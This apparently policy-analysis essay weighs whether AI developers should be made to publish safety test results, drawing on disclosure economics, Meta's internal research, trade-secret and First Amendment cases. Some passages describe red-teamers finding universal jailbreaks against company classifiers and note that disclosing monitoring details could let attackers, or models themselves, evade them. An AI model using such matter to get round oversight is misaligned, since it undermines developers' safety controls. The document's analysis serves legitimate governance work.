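| The company's choice | No duty to publish | Duty to publish | Duty to publish, and a fine of 40 for not testing |
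|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 26 | −30 | −30 |
| Quick test | 44.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| No test | 0 | 0 | −40 |

The quick test is the most profitable choice in every column, but the duty to publish raises its advantage over the thorough test from 18.5 to 60.5. Even if readers knew to give the company no credit for passing a quick test, the company would still choose it, because it would expect to lose 17, compared with 30 on the thorough test or 40 on the fine. A law that requires testing must therefore also define an adequate test.

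Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure duty would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much testing companies do, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They point out that American safety rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. Regulators would find it even harder to write a list of tests for AI models, which acquire new abilities every few months.

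### How well AI fits the theory

AI developers have reasons to test their models whatever they are required to publish. The abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that customers want. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told CBS News that a model that could help make a biological weapon could usually help make vaccines too. A company that hopes to sell its model to drug makers will therefore want to measure the model's skill in biology, whatever the disclosure rules. It has less commercial reason to find out how the model would help a terrorist if its safeguards were removed.

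The theory also leaves out much of what makes testing valuable in AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, the company can't make its product safer after learning the result, so testing matters only because it helps customers decide what to buy. AI developers, however, can retrain a system, restrict access or cancel a release. If a duty to disclose led them to test less, society would lose those safety measures as well as the information. But publication also has larger benefits than in their model, because it helps other developers and people who never bought the product.

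Strict liability could reduce the conflict between testing and disclosure. It makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, however careful the company was. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because customers who will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, so the conflict remains for careful companies.

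Strict liability would work less well for catastrophic risks, because a developer can't pay for more damage than its money and insurance cover, and compensation can't help people who have died. It would work better for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim survives and can claim its costs.

A government can also find out things that customers can't. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a company is ignorant, but that the state can sometimes discover what a company knows by making people testify under oath and demanding documents. California's lawsuit supports the assumption about the state, if California is right that OpenAI told investigators about many incidents it had not made public.

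### Meta's research on its users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had meant to keep some of its research private, but the public saw it in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which reported on them that September. On one slide, staff had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

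The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image, and that on most of the survey's topics, struggling girls said Instagram did more good than harm. The research recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them, so it could not show that the app had caused their problems.

Another study came closer to testing cause and effect. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less, according to a filing by American school districts suing Meta. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the districts accuse Meta of ending the work and withholding the results. An employee quoted in the filing compared this with tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were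 harmful and kept the information to themselves.

Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. This is a reason for caution about the result, but Meta could also have responded by running a better study.

Meta ended Project Mercury before Haugen's leak, when no law required it to publish the results. In the simplest version of the theory, a company that is free to hide bad results will keep testing. However, a company that expects leaks and lawsuits is not entirely free to hide bad results. In the worked example, even with no duty to publish, testing stops being worthwhile once the expected cost of a hidden bad result rises from 20 to more than 150.

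The best evidence that exposure discouraged research comes from Meta's virtual-reality business. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the safety of children using its headsets. Sattizahn said Meta's lawyers tightened their control over such research after the 2021 leak. The whistleblowers accused the company of telling researchers to avoid collecting evidence of harm to children, and of deleting some of the evidence they did collect.

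Meta denied suppressing research and said the allegations relied on a few selected examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. That number makes it unlikely that Meta stopped such research altogether, but it doesn't show how many proposals the company's lawyers rejected or whether they removed the most important questions from the approved studies.

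In March 2026, two juries found against Meta in trials where the plaintiffs used internal documents as evidence. A New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal.

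Meta earns more than $375 million in a day, but thousands of similar claims were pending, so it could eventually have to pay far more. Other companies may conclude from the verdicts that it is risky to have unfavourable research on file. They could also conclude that it is risky to ignore such research or contradict it in public. Which lesson they draw will depend partly on whether courts treat a company that never looked for a danger more leniently than one that found it.

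Nobody can tell from these events how much research Meta would have done without the leak. The company has not published a list of the studies it considered, and studies that researchers decide not to propose leave no record. Both the whistleblowers and Meta have an interest in how people see the company's conduct. Meta's virtual-reality business also changed for ordinary commercial reasons during the same years.

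A leak also differs from a legal duty because Haugen's documents exposed one company while its competitors could keep their research private. Under a general duty, every large developer would publish on the same terms and could explain a result when releasing it, instead of defending it weeks after a hostile headline. This might make bad results less damaging to publish. But a duty would also make exposure certain, whereas a company that relies on secrecy may hope that nobody will leak. Meta's history shows that fear of exposure can plausibly discourage research, but not whether a disclosure law would have the same effect.

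### Do companies gain from sounding the alarm?

The theory assumes that news of a danger costs a company money, but some of Anthropic's critics think the company profits from such news. CBS News reports that people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to improve Anthropic's reputation and business, a criticism summed up as "safety theater".

If critics are right that AI companies profit from alarming results, the objection that a duty to publish would discourage testing is weaker, because companies would have good reason to look for such results. But both criticisms could be true of different kinds of disclosure. A warning that future AI may be extraordinarily powerful also advertises the product, but it is hard to advertise a model by admitting that it obeys malicious requests more often than competing models do. Anthropic published a similar admission about Opus 5.5.

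Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, criticized the warnings on different grounds in a letter to Amodei on 5 October 2026. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and said investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for the company.

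Senator Moreno complains of inconsistency and needless panic, which is almost the opposite of the charge that fear is good for business. His complaint is also a weak argument against disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and if Anthropic's managers believe the danger is real, investors have more reason than most people to hear about it. Moreno has a better point when he says the warnings leave out how the technology could protect Americans against the same threats.

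Amodei had already defended his warnings in August, after the investor Gavin Baker said they had helped turn Americans against data centres. According to The Indian Express (2026), Amodei replied that he had given about equal attention to risks and benefits. He said the public distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

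He also rejected the idea that regulation simply hands power to large companies, since many people see it as a way to restrain them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, answered that rich industries often persuade governments to write the rules they want. A company could do this with a disclosure law, for example by persuading legislators to require the documents it already produces. That risk is a reason to examine what a bill requires of each company, but it doesn't affect whether a particular safety result is true.

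When CBS News asked Amodei in 2025 about the charge of safety theater, he replied that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims, while others depended on the future and would sometimes prove wrong. Publication helps with the first kind. Anyone alarmed by the company's warnings about biological weapons, for example, could read the low feasibility scores in the system card for Mythos 5.2.

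## Limits on publication: dangerous details, trade secrets and free speech

Anthropic could publish those feasibility scores because nobody can learn how to make a weapon from a mark out of ten. Publishing everything behind the scores would be riskier, because tests of dangerous abilities can produce a lot of what researchers call information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Companies can also object that publishing results would give away trade secrets, and that in the United States a law forcing them to publish may violate their right to free speech. Each objection applies to some parts of a safety report much more than to others.

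### What a test could teach an attacker

After a test like Anthropic's in biology, a developer has the tasks, the volunteers' conversations with the model, their finished plans, the expert graders' comments on those plans, the scores and a judgment on whether the model crossed the company's threshold.

The verdict is the safest of these to publish. At most, an attacker could learn from it that one model is more useful than another, which they could often find out by trying both. The developer can also outline the method, including the number of volunteers, their training, the time they were given and how the experts awarded marks. Readers need these details to judge whether the verdict is reasonable.

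Only vetted readers should see the tasks, the model's answers and the experts' detailed comments. The tasks may show which steps specialists consider hardest, and a correct answer may help someone get past one of them. A comment on why a plan failed can be just as useful to an attacker, because it shows what to fix. Publishing the tasks and answers would also spoil the test, since later models could learn the answers during training.

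A developer can explain a verdict without publishing dangerous details. For instance, Anthropic's published criticisms of Mythos 5.2's judgment explain the low scores but are too general to help anyone fix a failed plan.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. They argue that developers can generally describe their alignment practices without revealing a specific weakness, but that describing a particular classifier or monitoring system could show people how to get around it.

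Outsiders can examine these details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These weaknesses might have remained if the companies had kept the systems secret from all outsiders.

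A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weakness before publishing it. A developer that has released a model's weights, as with GLM-5.3, can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded, so a method of defeating the model's safeguards could remain useful to attackers for years. The developer should withhold the method for longer, but it can still report that the model has a dangerous ability so that potential victims can prepare.

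### Models that competitors have not seen

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes steps to protect. Safety results mostly describe what a model can do rather than how the company built it, and competitors can test a released model themselves. The trade secret objection to disclosure is stronger for a model deployed internally, because competitors may not know that it exists.

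Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure for four categories of information about models that developers use internally.

| Category | What outsiders could learn | Risk of publishing it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including benchmark scores and the share of computing power that internal models use | How fast AI research is speeding up and how dangerous the models may be | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own research | Inform regulators and auditors first, then publish after a delay or in summary |
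| Usage, including the models' tasks and how much people supervise them | Where a mistake could do the most damage | Competitors copy the company's working methods | Publish general descriptions and share the details in confidence |
| Safety measures, including monitoring and attempts to defeat it | Whether the company can control its models | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn to evade the measures | Publish a general account and use secure channels for the rest |
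| Governance, including access rules and forbidden uses | Whether the company manages its models responsibly | Companies avoid examining their own practices for fear of publicity | Publish a summary and allow confidential outside reviews |

The paper covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use them too. This is a sensible definition for a law to adopt, because if a reporting duty covered only models that no outsider could use, a developer could avoid it by giving one customer access.

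Companies already volunteer some of this information. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic revealed an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from its Mythos Preview model, and that OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Neither company could easily argue that such facts are always trade secrets. But both facts are good advertising, and a company might be less willing to reveal how many changes to its training systems were made without review by a human expert.

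The paper would prioritise four items: the share of changes that experts review, the worrying behaviours a company monitors and its planned response, the safeguards on its internal models, and how those models' abilities differ from those of its public ones. It proposes reports at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. It does not estimate the cost but predicts that most of it would come from the initial setup.

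A company that claims a trade secret may have to specify what the secret is. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they use to train generative AI models. xAI challenged the law in court, partly on trade-secret grounds. The judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A disclosure law could apply the same standard to redactions, so that a company could not remove a whole page because one sentence on it is secret.

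### How a redaction could hide bad news

Suppose a developer publishes its biology exercise but removes one paragraph, citing trade secrets. Readers can't tell whether the missing paragraph describes software the company wrote to grade the plans or discloses that experts thought two of the plans would work.

California requires developers to explain their redactions in general terms. It would be more helpful if a law required them to explain each redaction and say whether the passage contains a test result. Readers would then know that a result was missing and could ask about it.

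The regulator should also receive an unredacted copy. Under California's law the company keeps this copy, so officials may have no reason to ask for it. If they already had it, they could compare it with the published version and notice if the company had removed only its bad results. But the FDA was slow to collect tobacco documents, which is a reason not to assume that officials would make the comparison.

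An independent auditor could compare the full and public versions and publish a short statement confirming that each removed passage matched the stated reason for removing it, and that the public version didn't make the model look safer than the full one did. This would give the public some assurance without revealing anything dangerous, as long as the company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor.

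A law can protect security and trade secrets without letting companies redact test results to avoid embarrassment, and it should not let them do so. Charnock and colleagues include bad publicity among the risks of disclosure, and suggest that reviewers could keep their findings confidential so that companies are more open with them. Confidentiality may well encourage openness, but a Purdue employee also raised the fear of bad press when asking whether to write up the withdrawal data.

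The paper takes the optimistic view that developers have only weak incentives to mislead people in their reports, because regulators can later use the written record against them. If OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, as California alleges, that is a reason to want stronger checks. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models. METR has since had such access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for the first assessment to compare the risks of internal deployment across companies.

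### When the government makes a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. If a developer challenged a duty to publish test results, the outcome would depend largely on which standard the court applied. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

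- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this.

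The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still have to pay other costs of the lawsuit, and Ohio reprimanded him for the omission. The Court upheld that part of the reprimand because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about its services. The state didn't have to prove that no milder rule would have worked.

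The Supreme Court limited the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which encourage women not to have abortions, to disclose certain information about their services. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Stenz points out in *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019) that other courts had asked only whether the required information was true. After this decision, even an undisputed fact could fall outside the test if its subject was controversial.

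Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a law that made every developer warn of one would probably not qualify for the lenient test.

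In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked part of a state law on social media. The law required large companies to report to the Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. Judge Milan Smith held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. The court objected that companies had to reveal their "policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). It did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

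The same court blocked another California law that required online companies to report on the risks their products posed to children. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on" the danger of harmful content. AI developers could compare this duty with a requirement to assess catastrophic risk, although judging whether a model can help make a weapon does not raise the same concerns about censorship as judging what content is harmful.

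### xAI's case and the climate ruling

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is an early test of how these precedents apply to AI. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide which model to use, as the passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) show. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test, since the Supreme Court had used the latter only in cases about misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he thought it too early to tell whether the law demanded too much, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

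xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could invalidate other transparency laws as well.

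The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before the hearing. It concerned two California laws for large companies. One requires them to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The Ninth Circuit treated three kinds of information differently:

| What companies had to report | How the court classified it | Result for now |
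|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Commercial speech | The duty stands |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Noncommercial speech | Probably unconstitutional |
| The risks that climate change poses to the business | Noncommercial speech | Probably unconstitutional |

The court compared a company's own emissions figures to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports, by contrast, required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans. The court considered these to be subjective judgments on a politically contested topic.

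This preliminary ruling was decided two to one, and a higher court may change it. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked the emissions law entirely. He argued that company-level figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

### Reporting a result and giving an opinion

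Suppose California required Anthropic to publish the feasibility scores from its biology exercise. The scores describe the company's own model, much as emissions figures describe a company's own factories. Under the climate ruling, the state would have a good chance of defending the requirement, at least if a court accepted that the scores help customers or investors.

Suppose the law instead required Anthropic to publish its opinion of how likely the model was to contribute to a catastrophe. The company would have to predict what attackers will do, how well its safeguards will hold and what other models will make possible. A court could see this as the kind of speculation it rejected in the climate case. California could answer that the opinion is closer to a product warning, because the company would be assessing its own product rather than a disputed question of public policy. It is unclear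 which argument would win.

SB 53 combines the two duties, since large developers must summarise both their risk assessments and the results. Because developers choose their own tests and thresholds, the state can argue that the law only makes them reveal work they have already done. A challenger could reply that the state defines catastrophic risk and makes companies discuss it even if they reject the definition.

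Legislators can replace some of these opinions with facts by requiring developers to set their thresholds before testing. A developer would then report that its model scored 7 against a limit of 6, rather than that the model "poses an acceptable risk". The advance thresholds that thezvi wanted for readers' sake would therefore also make the duty to publish easier to defend in court.

The people most at risk may not be customers, which strengthens the economic case for a disclosure duty but weakens the legal one. Speech is easier to classify as commercial when it informs someone's decision to buy or invest. California could have more trouble defending a duty to publish facts about a model that a company uses only internally, since nobody else can buy it.

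Sending a report to an official doesn't necessarily avoid the free-speech problem, since the social media companies had to send theirs to the Attorney General. A duty to run a test may be legally safer, because it mainly regulates conduct. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts review rules about conduct more leniently, although conduct can be hard to distinguish from speech and the Supreme Court has seldom upheld a law on this ground.

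Legislators should also put factual results and risk opinions in separate provisions. In the climate case, a lower court must now decide whether the emissions law can stand without its rules on third parties. If it can't, California could lose the valid part of the law too.

### Who should see what

The table lists suggested recipients for each kind of information, given all three objections. Regulators and auditors can also see anything the public can.

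| Information | Who should receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, and whether they crossed a threshold set in advance | The public | They are facts about the developer's own model and don't explain how to cause harm |
| The test method in outline | The public | Readers need it to interpret the scores |
| Test questions, the model's answers and detailed comments on failed plans | A regulator and an auditor with vetted specialists | They could help an attacker, and publishing them would spoil the test |
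| A general description of safeguards | The public | People can judge the developer's approach without learning how to defeat it |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | A regulator and an auditor; the public once the developer has fixed them | Early publication would help attackers, but outsiders need to check that repairs happen |
| The kinds of work that internal models do, and how much people supervise them | The public, in summary | A summary shows where the risks lie without revealing working methods |
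| Unannounced models and how much computing power they use | A regulator and an auditor; the public after a delay | Competitors could exploit the information now, but much of its value to them will fade |
| The developer's opinion of the overall risk | A regulator; the public if the developer agrees | Compulsory publication may be unconstitutional, and even a confidential duty could face a challenge |
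| Redacted passages | A regulator receives the full text, an auditor checks it, and the public gets the reasons | Someone outside the company must confirm that it has not hidden bad news |
| Results that are merely embarrassing | The public | Embarrassment doesn't endanger security or reveal a trade secret |
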